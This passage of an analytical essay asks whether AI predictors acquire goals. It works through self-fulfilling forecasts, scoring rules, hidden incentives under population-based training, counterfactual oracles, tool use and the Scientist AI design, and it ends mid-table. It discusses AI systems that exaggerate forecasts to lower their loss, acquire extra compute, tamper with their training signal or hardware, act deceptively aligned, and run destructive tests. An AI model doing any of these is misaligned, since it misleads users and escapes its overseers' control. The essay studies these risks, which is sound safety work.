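Let q be the probability that the network announces, and suppose that the actual probability of a shortage is then

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

If customers read that a shortage is impossible, one still happens 20% of the time. If they read that a shortage is certain, they hoard, and it happens 90% of the time. Assuming the probability rises linearly between these extremes, publishing a forecast of q makes the probability 0.2 + 0.7q, so only a forecast of 2/3 matches the probability it produces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty, since it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public.

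Now suppose that the network's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if there is a shortage and q² if there isn't. Its average is

(q − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures the gap between the announced and the actual probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when f is one half. A forecaster without influence over the event can reduce only the first term, but this one can reduce both. At q = 2/3 the gap is zero and the error is 0.22. At q = 1 the actual probability is 0.9, so the first term rises to 0.01 but the second falls to 0.09, and the total error is 0.10.

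Announcing that a shortage is certain more than halves the error of the honest forecast and raises the probability of a shortage from 0.67 to 0.9. The announcement is also false, because one month in ten has no shortage. Even announcing a probability of 0, which is badly wrong, gives an error of 0.20, lower than that of the honest forecast.

The score favours predictable months, whether or not they bring a shortage. If f were 0.1 + 0.7q, the forecast with the lowest error would be 0, and announcing it would make a shortage less likely than announcing the honest forecast of 1/3. Favouring predictable months is still a way of ranking states of the world, so a network that picks its announcement by this ranking has a goal under the working definition, although the loss formula measures only accuracy.

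The logarithmic loss used for the diagnosis network grows without limit as a wrong prediction approaches certainty, so announcing 1 is no longer the best option. The best announcement is about 0.96, which makes the actual probability 0.87 and lowers the average loss from 0.64 to 0.45.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, which normally gives the honest forecast the best expected score, there are situations where the only honest forecast scores worse than some other forecast. This happens even when changing the forecast changes the probability by a smaller amount. If one draws the response f at random from a suitably smooth family, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

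The misstatement can be large even when the forecaster gains little from it. Under squared error with two outcomes, the announced probability can differ from the actual one by up to half the slope of f, and simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues show that this limit is tight for slopes up to 0.5. If f = 0.26 + 0.5q, the honest forecast is 0.52, with an expected error of 0.2496. Announcing 1 makes the actual probability 0.76, so the forecast is off by 24 percentage points, but the expected error falls by only about 0.01, to 0.24.

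Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like. But these rules penalize the same misstatement far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on them might learn to predict well only in part of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast this close to honesty. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modeled two-outcome forecasts with audits. He found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in this model, and proposed a simple class of rules that does deter it.

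Requiring a forecaster to be honest wouldn't always determine its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because of how readers respond to the prediction, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest forecasts. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that ranked its honest options by error would rule out 0.6 but rank 0.1 and 0.9 equally, even though a run is unlikely after the first and likely after the second.

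Honesty doesn't guarantee a low error either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest error of any model in its class. For example, if an event's probability always equals the announced one, every forecast is honest, but a forecast of 0.5 has the largest error.

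### Whether anything computes the influence

Whether a network would announce that a shortage is certain depends on how it makes its forecasts. It might treat the event as unaffected by its forecast. Suppose it forecasts from hypotheses about stock and demand, and after each long run of months, engineers retrain it on what happened. If it starts by announcing 0, shortages occur 20% of the time, so it learns to announce 0.2. That raises the frequency to 0.34, and announcing 0.34 raises it to 0.44. The forecasts climb toward 2/3 and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. If the network began by announcing 1, shortages would occur only 90% of the time, so retraining would lower its forecast.

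This network has no preference about the supplier's stock, yet its forecasts more than triple the frequency of shortages. Influence alone is therefore poor evidence of a goal. In the bank example, retraining moves a forecast of 0.5 down to 0.1 and a forecast of 0.7 up to 0.9, so whether the bank gets into trouble would depend on how the network happened to be initialized.

A small asymmetry can have the same effect. One participant in an online discussion imagined a predictor that chooses between outcomes A and B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and draws each prediction at random according to those beliefs. Since B occurs slightly more often than the predictor expects, its belief in B grows until it predicts only B, so it settles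 on the more predictable outcome without searching for it.

A different network might compute the effect of its own answer. It would represent f, compute the error each possible announcement would produce, and select the announcement with the lowest error. This is structured like the search in the Sokoban networks, with announcements in place of pushes. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) begins by distinguishing a player who predicts a loss from one who decides to throw the match, though both have, in some sense, the same view of the future. The network that announces a certain shortage is closer to the player who throws the match, because it computes that the shortage will result partly from the announcement it has selected.

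A network could know about its influence without using it in this way. It could instead use f to find the forecast that matches the outcome it leads to, and announce 2/3. Which it does depends on its criterion for choosing between announcements. The two criteria are easy to confuse because people describe both as accuracy.

Finally, a training process can reward a network for influencing outcomes even when no part of the network computes that influence. Suppose a company trains twenty copies of the forecaster, gives each to a different supplier for several years, and keeps the copy with the lowest error. Most copies announce a shortage probability of about 2/3. One tends to round high probabilities up to 1 and contains no representation of customers. Its error is 0.10, against 0.22 for the others, so the company keeps it. If customers had ignored the forecasts, the probability of a shortage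 would have stayed at 0.2, the same copy would have had an error of 0.80, and the company would have discarded it. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the copy and the selection process together have a goal, as a thermostat and its designers do.

| How the forecast comes about | Announcement | Probability of a shortage | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on each result as given | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
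| Computing f and choosing the honest forecast | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Computing f and choosing the lowest error | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Selecting copies by their results | 1, if some copy announces it | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Engineers may have good commercial reasons to move down this table. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a performatively stable model can have a very high error on the outcomes it brings about, and recommends that learners actively anticipate their effects instead of retraining until nothing changes. This is sound advice for minimizing error, but following it would add a goal to the predictor, so it doesn't suit someone who wants a predictor without goals.

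### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Abram Demski explored these possibilities in a 2019 story whose characters disagree about what a machine called the Predict-O-Matic will do. An intern argues that several forecasts may be self-fulfilling, so the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that training only moves each output toward what was observed, so the machine may never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could go in circles. For instance, if a forecast of a shortage made customers cancel their orders, retraining might make the forecasts alternate between shortage and no shortage forever. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which a trader can profit by betting on a surprising event and then causing it. Demski later explained that the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of the characters had got it right, and admitted to being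 very uncertain about all of it.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes accurate forecasts, but the machine would have no special reason to identify itself with the box. A commenter objected that training favours simple networks, and a network could be simpler if it used the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the forecaster in its model of the world.

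Another commenter traced much of the disagreement to people imagining different kinds of training. If the situations and outcomes are fixed in advance, no prediction can affect the data used to judge it. If the machine forecasts the real future and people train it on what follows, they may believe they are doing supervised learning while actually doing something closer to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. This distinction explains more than the argument about self-awareness does, because the company with twenty copies got an exaggerating forecaster even though no copy had a concept of itself.

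John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a related way that a predictor without self-awareness can make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a predictor has learned that some device's forecasts always come true. To forecast next month, it predicts what the device will announce and how people will respond, revises its guess about the announcement, and repeats this until the guess stops changing. The device may be the predictor itself, but the process doesn't require the predictor to have learned that. In the supplier example, the sequence 0.2, 0.34, 0.44 would then occur within a single computation instead of over years of retraining. It would still end at the honest forecast, so this process produces self-fulfilling predictions but not exaggerated ones.

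The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* goes further, arguing that a predictor tends toward pursuing its objective by any available means, including manipulative answers and tampering with its own hardware. For example, a system told to maximize its accuracy at predicting a camera's images would do best by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever. The post acknowledges that developers need not train a network on that objective directly. But it argues that a general predictor already makes thousands of small choices for every answer, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking, and that training has shaped these choices to serve accuracy. Once the predictor understands that its answers affect the world, choosing the answers to serve accuracy too is a natural extension. The argument is meant to hold even if the training data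 were fixed.

A commenter's main objection is that gradient updates would remove any such tendency. If part of a network makes its current prediction worse to make later ones easier, the update weakens that part, because the calculation includes the worse prediction but not the later benefit.

The supplier example shows that the objection covers more than sacrifices for later predictions. Putting f into the error formula gives 0.2 + 0.3q − 0.4q², whose slope at q = 1 is −0.5, so a learner that took its influence into account would push the forecast upward. But an ordinary update holds the outcome fixed. For outcome y, which is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise, the slope of the squared error is 2(q − y). At q = 1, where y averages 0.9, this slope averages +0.2, and the update lowers the forecast. Gradient training moves the exaggerated forecast back toward 2/3 even though exaggeration gives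 a lower loss.

The commenter proposed that such training resembles minimizing the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could have achieved in the resulting world. For the supplier, that subtracts f(1 − f) and leaves (q − f)², which is zero only at 2/3. The post's writer answered that, in general, a predictor could also minimize this quantity by making the world so random that no other predictor could do better. The commenter replied that gradient training wouldn't lead there, because as long as some pattern remains in the data, an update improves the predictor's use of the pattern and doesn't reward destroying it.

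The writer also suggested that a smart consequentialist would be deceptively aligned and predict normally until training was over. The commenter pointed out that by the same reasoning one could "predict" networks that behave well in training and afterwards output only pictures of paperclips. A low training loss is compatible with any behaviour that appears only after training, so one needs a reason to expect deception in particular. A half-formed consequentialist would also sometimes mistake training for deployment and predict less accurately, so training would weaken it before it became skilled.

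That is a strong reply to the idea of a schemer growing gradually inside a predictor. It is weaker against the original argument about generalization, which doesn't require deception. Announcements change nothing in fixed data, so "match the event" and "choose the answer that will have the lowest error once announced" give identical answers and the same loss, as in the mazes where every door was red. The first rule seems more likely to be learned, because the second requires the network to work out the effects of announcements, which never lowers the loss on fixed data. But this is a guess about which rule training finds more easily, and the gradient argument doesn't prove it.

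### Incentives that ordinary training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) directly tested the difference between gradient updates and selection. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour could improve a system's performance but its learning method never leads it to that behaviour. They built very small tasks that certainly had an incentive to change the data, and looked at which learning methods responded to it.

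In the first task, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Predictors trained by plain gradient descent almost never made such guesses.

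Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a network side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The loss formula stayed the same, but large populations now often learned the high guess. Copies that had made the future easier to predict had lower errors at the next comparison, so the process copied their weights.

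The second task was a game in which a player plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the player half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An algorithm that counts only the immediate reward should never cooperate, and the basic version almost never did without an outer selection step. When population-based training supplied that step, cooperation was frequent, even when selection took place after every single step, before the later reward could arrive. The researchers' explanation is that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the copies are compared.

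A hidden incentive can also appear without selection. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to ignore the future, and they used no population. It still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The cause was again a correlation between the current move and the previous one. So a one-step objective doesn't guarantee that a system ignores its influence.

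A third experiment simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles people would click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners don't pick up the incentive. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, so we can't infer from it how much real recommenders change their readers. The experiment does show that changing the learning method can change how much a recommender influences readers, even when the measure of success stays the same.

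Their remedy, context swapping, moves each copy to a different environment at every step, so the benefit of making an environment more predictable goes to a rival copy. It worked well in the two small tasks, apart from some runs with small populations, but not in the news simulation. It wouldn't work for the motor supplier either. There the forecaster is rewarded for an exaggerated forecast in the same step, so a copy that announces 1 would get an error of 0.10 at every supplier it visited. To remove that advantage, the company would have to stop choosing copies by what happens after their forecasts go out, a change that is part of consequence-invariant training.

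### Denying the child on the grass

Philosophers have found the same trade-off in accounts of rational belief. On one account, accuracy is the basic good for beliefs, and people should have whatever beliefs best promote it. Hilary Greaves tested this idea in 2013 with a story about Emily, who is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read Emily's mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her.

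If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, as she can plainly see, then x = 1 and each of the ten other children comes out with probability one half. Her best prediction for each is 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can predict this with certainty, so her total error falls to 1, all of it from being wrong about the child she can see.

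Most people would call that irrational. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates options by what they would cause, could be adapted to handle most cases in which beliefs affect the facts, but that no theory of this type seemed to match that intuition here. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Greaves's examples of knowingly false belief involve several propositions at once. Their own results need only a single forecast of a two-outcome event, so a forecaster can have a reason to misreport without trading one belief against others.

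Konek and Levinstein reply to Greaves by separating a state of belief from the act of getting into it. They judge an act by what it brings about and a state of belief by how well it fits the world as it is, since belief, like the detective's list, is meant to match the world. Bringing ten children onto the lawn may count in favor of the act of disbelieving, but the belief that the lawn is empty is still false, so Emily's belief in the child is the better state. In the same way, if a shortage has a probability of 0.9, then 0.9 is a better degree of belief than 1, whatever made the shortage so likely.

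Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, agree that people have confused two projects. But much work in the field assumes Propriety, roughly the norm that a good measure of accuracy should make rational beliefs look best when judged by those same beliefs, and they argue that Propriety can't be true in epistemic decision theory as they think people should understand it.

Konek and Levinstein's reply is persuasive as an account of how one should assess beliefs. Whether it also describes trained networks is a separate question. A network could have eleven outputs, one for each child, and be trained on many visits to the garden, with the summerhouse children responding to its first output. Each gradient update compares the outputs with what happened on that visit, which it treats as fixed. The first child is always there, so updates push the first output toward 1, and the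 others settle at 0.5. These are the values that Konek and Levinstein recommend, and their total error is 2.5.

If we instead choose between copies of the same network by their total error, with the same loss, the winner is a copy that outputs 0 for the first child and 1 for the rest, for an error of 1. Neither result follows from the distinction between states and acts. The training method determines which of the two standards the network meets, so for networks the reply states a norm. One could insist that the winning copy's first output no longer counts as a belief. That would protect the philosophical claim, but people who rely on the output would be no better informed about the lawn.

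### Asking what would happen

If the trouble comes from letting the network choose an announcement, one remedy is to ask it how likely a shortage would be if q were announced. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) provides a framework for this by treating the announced prediction as one of the causes of the outcome. The network would give the probability of a shortage for each possible announcement, such as 0.2 for an announcement of 0, 0.55 for 0.5 and 0.9 for 1, and people would decide what to post. They could calculate the honest forecast of 2/3, or notice that any alarming number makes a shortage more likely and announce nothing.

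Boeken and colleagues study a more general version, in which forecasts are conditional on the variables through which they affect the outcome. In their simplified example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single probability can be right, because a high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But a pair of conditional forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the variables it is conditional on block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

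That requirement is hard to meet in practice because people also read the conditional answer. If the supplier's customers saw the curve, its steepness alone might start them hoarding. The condition "if 0.2 were posted" would then leave out the effect of seeing the curve.

The network also needs a way to learn the curve relating the posted number to the chance of a shortage. If the supplier has always posted 0.3 in similar months, and shortages followed 41% of the time, the records don't show how often shortages would have followed a different number. Many curves pass through that one point. To tell them apart, somebody would have to post different numbers, including some they believed were wrong.

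Scoring the answers brings back the original incentive in another form. Suppose a supplier can ration motors or do nothing, and will choose the option with the lower forecast probability of a shortage. The true probabilities are 0.3 with rationing and 0.9 without. If the network reports both correctly, the supplier rations, and the expected squared error is 0.21. If the network reports 1 for rationing and 0.9 for doing nothing, the supplier does nothing, and the expected squared error is 0.09. The false forecast for rationing is never tested because the supplier doesn't ration. Boeken and colleagues would call this report observationally correct, since it is right about the option taken, but counterfactually incorrect. They prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to prevent such misreporting, even when the conditions block every path of influence.

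One of the two proposed solutions ties the network's score to the supplier's interests, so that the network would gain when the supplier avoids a shortage. Adding a suitably scaled accuracy score then makes honest reports the best policy. This aligns the network with the supplier, but it also gives the network a stake in what happens, which a designer of a goal-free predictor wants to avoid.

Their other solution scores only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, and leaves out the error that comes from the event's unpredictability. For the posted shortage forecast, the score is (q − f)². A single outcome doesn't reveal f, but two independent outcomes under the same announcement would be enough to estimate the score, because (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages out to (q − f)². A forecast then scores no better for making the event more predictable. It is difficult, though, to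 find two comparable suppliers whose customers respond to the same forecast in the same way.

Competition might have a similar effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists a proposal for joint scoring rules that make forecasters compete. If each forecaster's score is its own result minus a rival's, making the event more predictable helps both equally and gives neither an advantage. A simpler precaution, which Oesterheld and colleagues attribute to Chen and others, is for the decision maker to sometimes choose at random. The supplier would then occasionally try rationing despite the bad forecast and discover that it works, but would also sometimes take an option that really is worse.

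Participants in the forum debate over consequentialist predictors considered asking the machine what would happen if it gave no answer. Such a "counterfactual oracle" reports 0.2 for the supplier, and it can't gain by manipulating anyone because its loss depends only on cases where nobody sees its output. But once the supplier posts 0.2, the probability rises to 0.34 and the report is no longer correct. The problem is worse for questions about the machine's own users. People who had consulted an expensive oracle and received a blank page would behave oddly, and the oracle would be predicting that odd behaviour. Participants also worried that an oracle might use a half-finished answer to influence events before completing it, and that the design would fail unless the oracle optimized only for the current question.

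One of them suggested asking instead about specific actions the operators might take, but noted that if the operators list their options, have the oracle predict how well each would turn out, and always carry out the one with the best prediction, the oracle and its operators together are maximizing expected utility. The supplier who picks the most favourable point on the curve is doing the same thing on a small scale. The goal comes from the people who choose, unless they also let the oracle write the list of options.

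## When the search chooses its own next steps

A search for explanations involves decisions even if nobody ever sees its conclusions. The workshop's diagnosis network can check all three faults, but a network looking for the cause of a very unusual breakdown might have thousands of candidates and time to check only a few. It would have to choose which one to check next.

Suppose two candidates are left. Checking A takes one step of computation and has a 0.3 probability of showing that A is the cause. Checking B takes four steps and succeeds with probability 0.6. The search stops as soon as a check succeeds. If it starts with A, it always takes one step and needs the other four 70% of the time, so the expected cost is

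1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 steps

Starting with B takes 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 steps on average. The search should therefore check A first, even though B is twice as likely to be the cause. The rule for ordering repairs, which ranks each cause by its probability divided by the number of steps needed to check it, also puts A first.

So an efficient search needs to rank its own possible activities as well as hypotheses, as Demski noticed in *Selection vs Control*. A good search algorithm chooses well what to evaluate next, and this is a controller's skill because the algorithm can't recover processing power it has already used. Whatever the search is looking for, the target of the controller inside it is to find it quickly. Demski adds that when evaluations use a lot of resources, it may be worth planning which points to test to learn the most about where good candidates lie.

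Preferring 3.8 steps to 4.4 is technically a preference about the world, since a computer's activity is part of the world, but it concerns only how the calculation goes. Whether the preference stays limited to the calculation depends on what the system can choose as a step.

### The value of a computation

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, separate the decision about what to compute from the decision about what to do in the real world. They trace the idea to the 1960s, when Matheson applied Howard's theory of the value of information to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald later developed it into a theory of sequential decisions. A computation is worth the improvement it is expected to make to the eventual decision, minus its cost. If only one more computation is possible, its value is

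expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost

In the earlier repair example, the best action was to replace the fuse, for an expected gain of 26. Suppose a long calculation would establish whether the motor has failed. Half the time the motor has failed, and replacing it gains 40. Otherwise the probability of a blown fuse rises to 0.56, and replacing the fuse has an expected gain of 54. The average is 47, which is 21 more than the expected gain without the calculation, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 21. The system should stop computing and act when no further computation is worth its cost.

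*Learning to select computations* (2017) treats beliefs as the states of this problem and computations as the actions, and assumes that computations "have no external effects". Hay and colleagues note that simulated moves differ in this way from a gambler's pulls on slot machines, since simulating a terrible chess move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A system can therefore freely examine disastrous options as long as it only simulates them.

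Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the gain. Knowing the fault for certain would raise the technician's expected gain from 26 to 67, so if each computation subtracts 1, the best policy performs at most 41 computations on average. It can occasionally lose more by computing than the decision is worth, because results may keep cancelling each other out.

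Finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out. Practical systems look only one step ahead or use other shortcuts, and a trained network would presumably learn shortcuts too.

### How far the steps reach

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of effects that a step in an algorithm can have. Some would be the same if the algorithm ran encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, while others pass through the outside world. He calls processing "within-universe" if anticipated effects of the second kind never make a step more or less likely, and "4th-wall-breaking" if they do.

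An ordinary network can't extend its computation during a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output. It can still give more weight to useful parts of the input, such as the operator's remark that the machine slowed, and ignore the serial number, and it would do the same in the bunker.

A language model that reasons in writing can choose how long to think. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to this choice. Each extra line takes time and electricity, but the model can rank possible lines by how much they help the answer and how long they take, without considering their other effects. If it writes a line to influence someone reading the reasoning, it is considering one of those other effects.

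Tool calls are harder to classify. A calculator can count as part of the algorithm. But *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that an agent may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, and that a tool may return information and act at the same time. For example, a maintenance program might have to restart a motor to report its condition. The 2017 assumption of no external effects then fails, and a system that ranks this call by how useful the report is will also be choosing whether to restart the motor.

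Experiments go furthest. The standard way to rank them is by expected information gain:

gain(e) = H(now) − Σ P(o | e) × H(after o)

Here e is an experiment, o is a possible outcome, and H is the entropy of the probabilities over hypotheses, −Σ P ln P. When those probabilities are correct, entropy is also the average logarithmic loss of a forecaster who reports them. Expected information gain is therefore the expected fall in the diagnosis network's loss.

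For the three faults, H is now 1.04. The table compares three tests, each of which would settle one question with certainty. The last column shows how much each test would improve the technician's expected gain from the repair.

| Question settled | Information gain | Value for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the fuse? | 0.59 | 16 |
| Is it the motor? | 0.69 | 21 |
| Is it the sensor? | 0.53 | 20 |

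If the motor test is unavailable, a system that aims only to diagnose the fault will test the fuse, while one that aims to repair it will test the sensor. The choice of test can therefore reveal different aims in two systems with identical beliefs.

A system that chooses tests only to improve its diagnosis can still do harm. Suppose there are two ways to test the motor. A meter gives the right answer 95% of the time. Applying far too much voltage always gives the right answer, because a working motor turns briefly before it burns out and a failed one doesn't move. The expected information gain is 0.49 for the meter and 0.69 for the destructive test. Ranking the tests by information gain alone puts the destructive one first, because the formula doesn't include damage to the motor.

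A system that carries out the top-ranked test is ranking states of the world, even if it values them only for what they reveal. If somebody rewired the motor so that the voltage test revealed nothing, the system would choose differently, and Kenton and colleagues use a causal test to check for this kind of change. A system goes from ranking beliefs to ranking states when a step's score depends on what the step does outside the calculation and the system takes the step for that reason. This can already happen with a tool call.

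Listing experiments by information gain doesn't go that far. A commenter on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues objected that such distinctions are shallow, since a network that classifies chess moves by quality becomes an agent as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". This is right about the system as a whole, because connecting the list of experiments to a laboratory robot would create an experimenter without changing the network's weights. But it matters who makes the connection, because people who only receive a list can decline to run an experiment that would burn out the motor.

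### When more computing power is worth having

In the example with A and B, the best plan takes 3.8 steps on average. If the search can also connect to a faster machine, that takes one step but halves the time each later step takes. Connecting first reduces the expected time to 1 + 3.8/2 = 2.9 steps at the original speed, so the search should do that even if nobody gave it a separate goal of acquiring hardware.

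If connecting took three steps, the total would be 4.9 and connecting would not be worthwhile. But a system with a hundred such searches ahead of it would reduce its total from 380 steps to 193 by connecting. A system therefore prefers more computing power only if it can choose to acquire it and its score counts the steps saved. The preference is much stronger if the score covers many future questions. The same reasoning applies to data, with information gain in place of saved steps.

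It is less certain whether a trained system would think of the option. In the discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argued that a system might have learned just to combine useful habits of thought, and that it wouldn't think to get control of more GPUs if nothing like that appeared in its training. Another participant described a spectrum from memorizing plans to making new plans as needed. The first participant's argument seems reasonable for systems that mostly memorize plans, but a system that makes new plans from everything it knows could find the option without having practised it.

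Whether a network learns to tamper with its own training also depends on the training method. Byrnes discusses row-hammering, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by accessing nearby memory very rapidly. Suppose one of a network's computations happened to corrupt its error signal in this way. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating weight updates, traces errors only through the intended operations, so it would be as likely to remove the trick as to keep it. Trial and error would keep the trick and improve it, because it reinforces whatever works. Developers can't backpropagate through a website or a laboratory, so they often train the choice of tools by trial and error. Backpropagation's protection against such tricks is therefore weakest for the steps that have the most effect outside the network.

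Developers have strong incentives to let systems choose their own steps anyway. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that systems that act will be more intelligent and more commercially useful than systems limited to answering questions. A trial that adapts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample, and concentrating measurements on the quantities hardest to estimate can improve efficiency by 50% or more over an even allocation. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a question-answering system by declining to act, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

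This is good evidence that choosing steps improves inference, but many of the choices on Gwern's list, such as where to direct attention or which existing examples to study, stay inside a computation or a dataset. Gwern would reply that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more with each layer it controls. That describes an incentive to extend control to more layers, but it doesn't show that developers can't stop at a chosen layer.

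### Why discovery might need chosen thoughts

Byrnes once hoped that a system trained purely on prediction could become both highly capable and safe, but he came to think that it would probably need reinforcement learning as well. To discover something, a mathematician considers one approach, then another, compares them, and pursues the more promising one. Each of these thoughts is a kind of action. A system can learn the right prediction from the data after making a wrong one, but when an idea leads nowhere, it has no data on which idea it should have had instead. It must therefore learn from results which thoughts are worth having, which is reinforcement learning applied to thinking.

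Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a similar view. He divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, and thinks evaluation is the main thing generative AI lacks, according to The Decoder's article *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*.

If Byrnes is right, a network that only ranks the hypotheses it is given won't make many discoveries, and a network that does will choose its thoughts for their value. In the theory of Hay and colleagues, a thought is valuable if it improves a later decision, and that decision could simply be which probability to report. Byrnes's argument therefore supports a need to rank thoughts, which the example with A and B also requires, but a further argument is needed to show that the network has preferences about the world.

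*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* includes the general expectation that learning algorithms will do what training optimizes them to do, and whatever helps them do it. If training rewards a system for good ideas and the system can obtain more computers, obtaining them would help it produce those ideas. Byrnes is fairly optimistic that a component trained only to model the world can be kept from doing anything dangerous, but he expects a larger system that plans with such a component to be dangerously misaligned by default.

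### A free generator and a neutral estimator

The Scientist AI proposal responds to this problem by having a generator propose hypotheses and arguments and a separate estimator assign probabilities to them. Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality only from the estimator. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them impartially. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful but untrusted prover.

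Bengio and colleagues describe how the components would work together. Suppose the question is whether the motor has failed, and the generator proposes the statement "the bearing is worn". The estimator gives this statement a probability of 0.4. It gives motor failure a probability of 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.25 if it isn't. The combined answer is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51

With many possible statements, the system would sample several sets of them and average the results.

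If the estimator were perfectly consistent, every statement would lead to the same answer, since each would divide up the same probability. The generator could make the answer easier to compute but couldn't change it. Real networks are inconsistent, so if the generator proposed "the fan is blocked" instead, the estimator's probabilities might combine to 0.60. A generator that somehow benefited from high answers could then learn which statements produce them. The training objective penalizes such inconsistencies, so the generator's influence should shrink as the estimator improves, but it won't disappear.

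Much of Byrnes's argument still applies after the split. The estimator can reject a bad idea but can't supply a good one that was never proposed, so the generator still has to learn which thoughts are worth having. But the split changes how much the generator's choices can do. If the generator only writes statements for the estimator, its choices can cause wrong estimates or waste computation. If it can also call tools, it may affect the world before the estimator has judged anything, unless something checks each call first. In the proposal, surrounding code called the scaffold does this check, and it can query the estimator for the probability that an action will cause harm.

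Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, agreed in an interview with Rob Wiblin that the design is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated. He said people had missed this partly because he focused on non-agentic predictors when presenting the design. The predictor is meant to have no goals, but systems built around it may have them.

The predictor is also not supposed to seek evidence. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want it to average over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. This avoids the burnt-out motor, but it means that some discoveries will have to come from others who run experiments.

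### Whether the rule on tool use creates a goal

Bengio and colleagues allow the overall system to search databases, run simulations and execute code. They permit tool use only when it reduces approximation error on the current query, and the predictor may use the result only as information to condition on. For any learned component that selects tool calls, a call should count as successful if it improves the training objective, J, and not if it achieves some effect in the world. J is zero only when the predictor's answers equal the posterior given a fixed dataset.

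The effect of a rule to improve accuracy depends on what the selector measures accuracy against, even though the aim sounds purely epistemic. Suppose the question is whether a motor will start tomorrow. The correct posterior, given the evidence supplied, is 0.5, but the network's quick answer is 0.7. One tool recalculates the answer from the maintenance log the network already has. Another tests the motor, after which the right answer will be either 0.95 or 0.05. A third cuts the power cable, so the motor certainly won't start.

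| Tool call | Answer | Squared gap from the original posterior | Expected squared error on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Recalculate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Test the motor | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cut the cable | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

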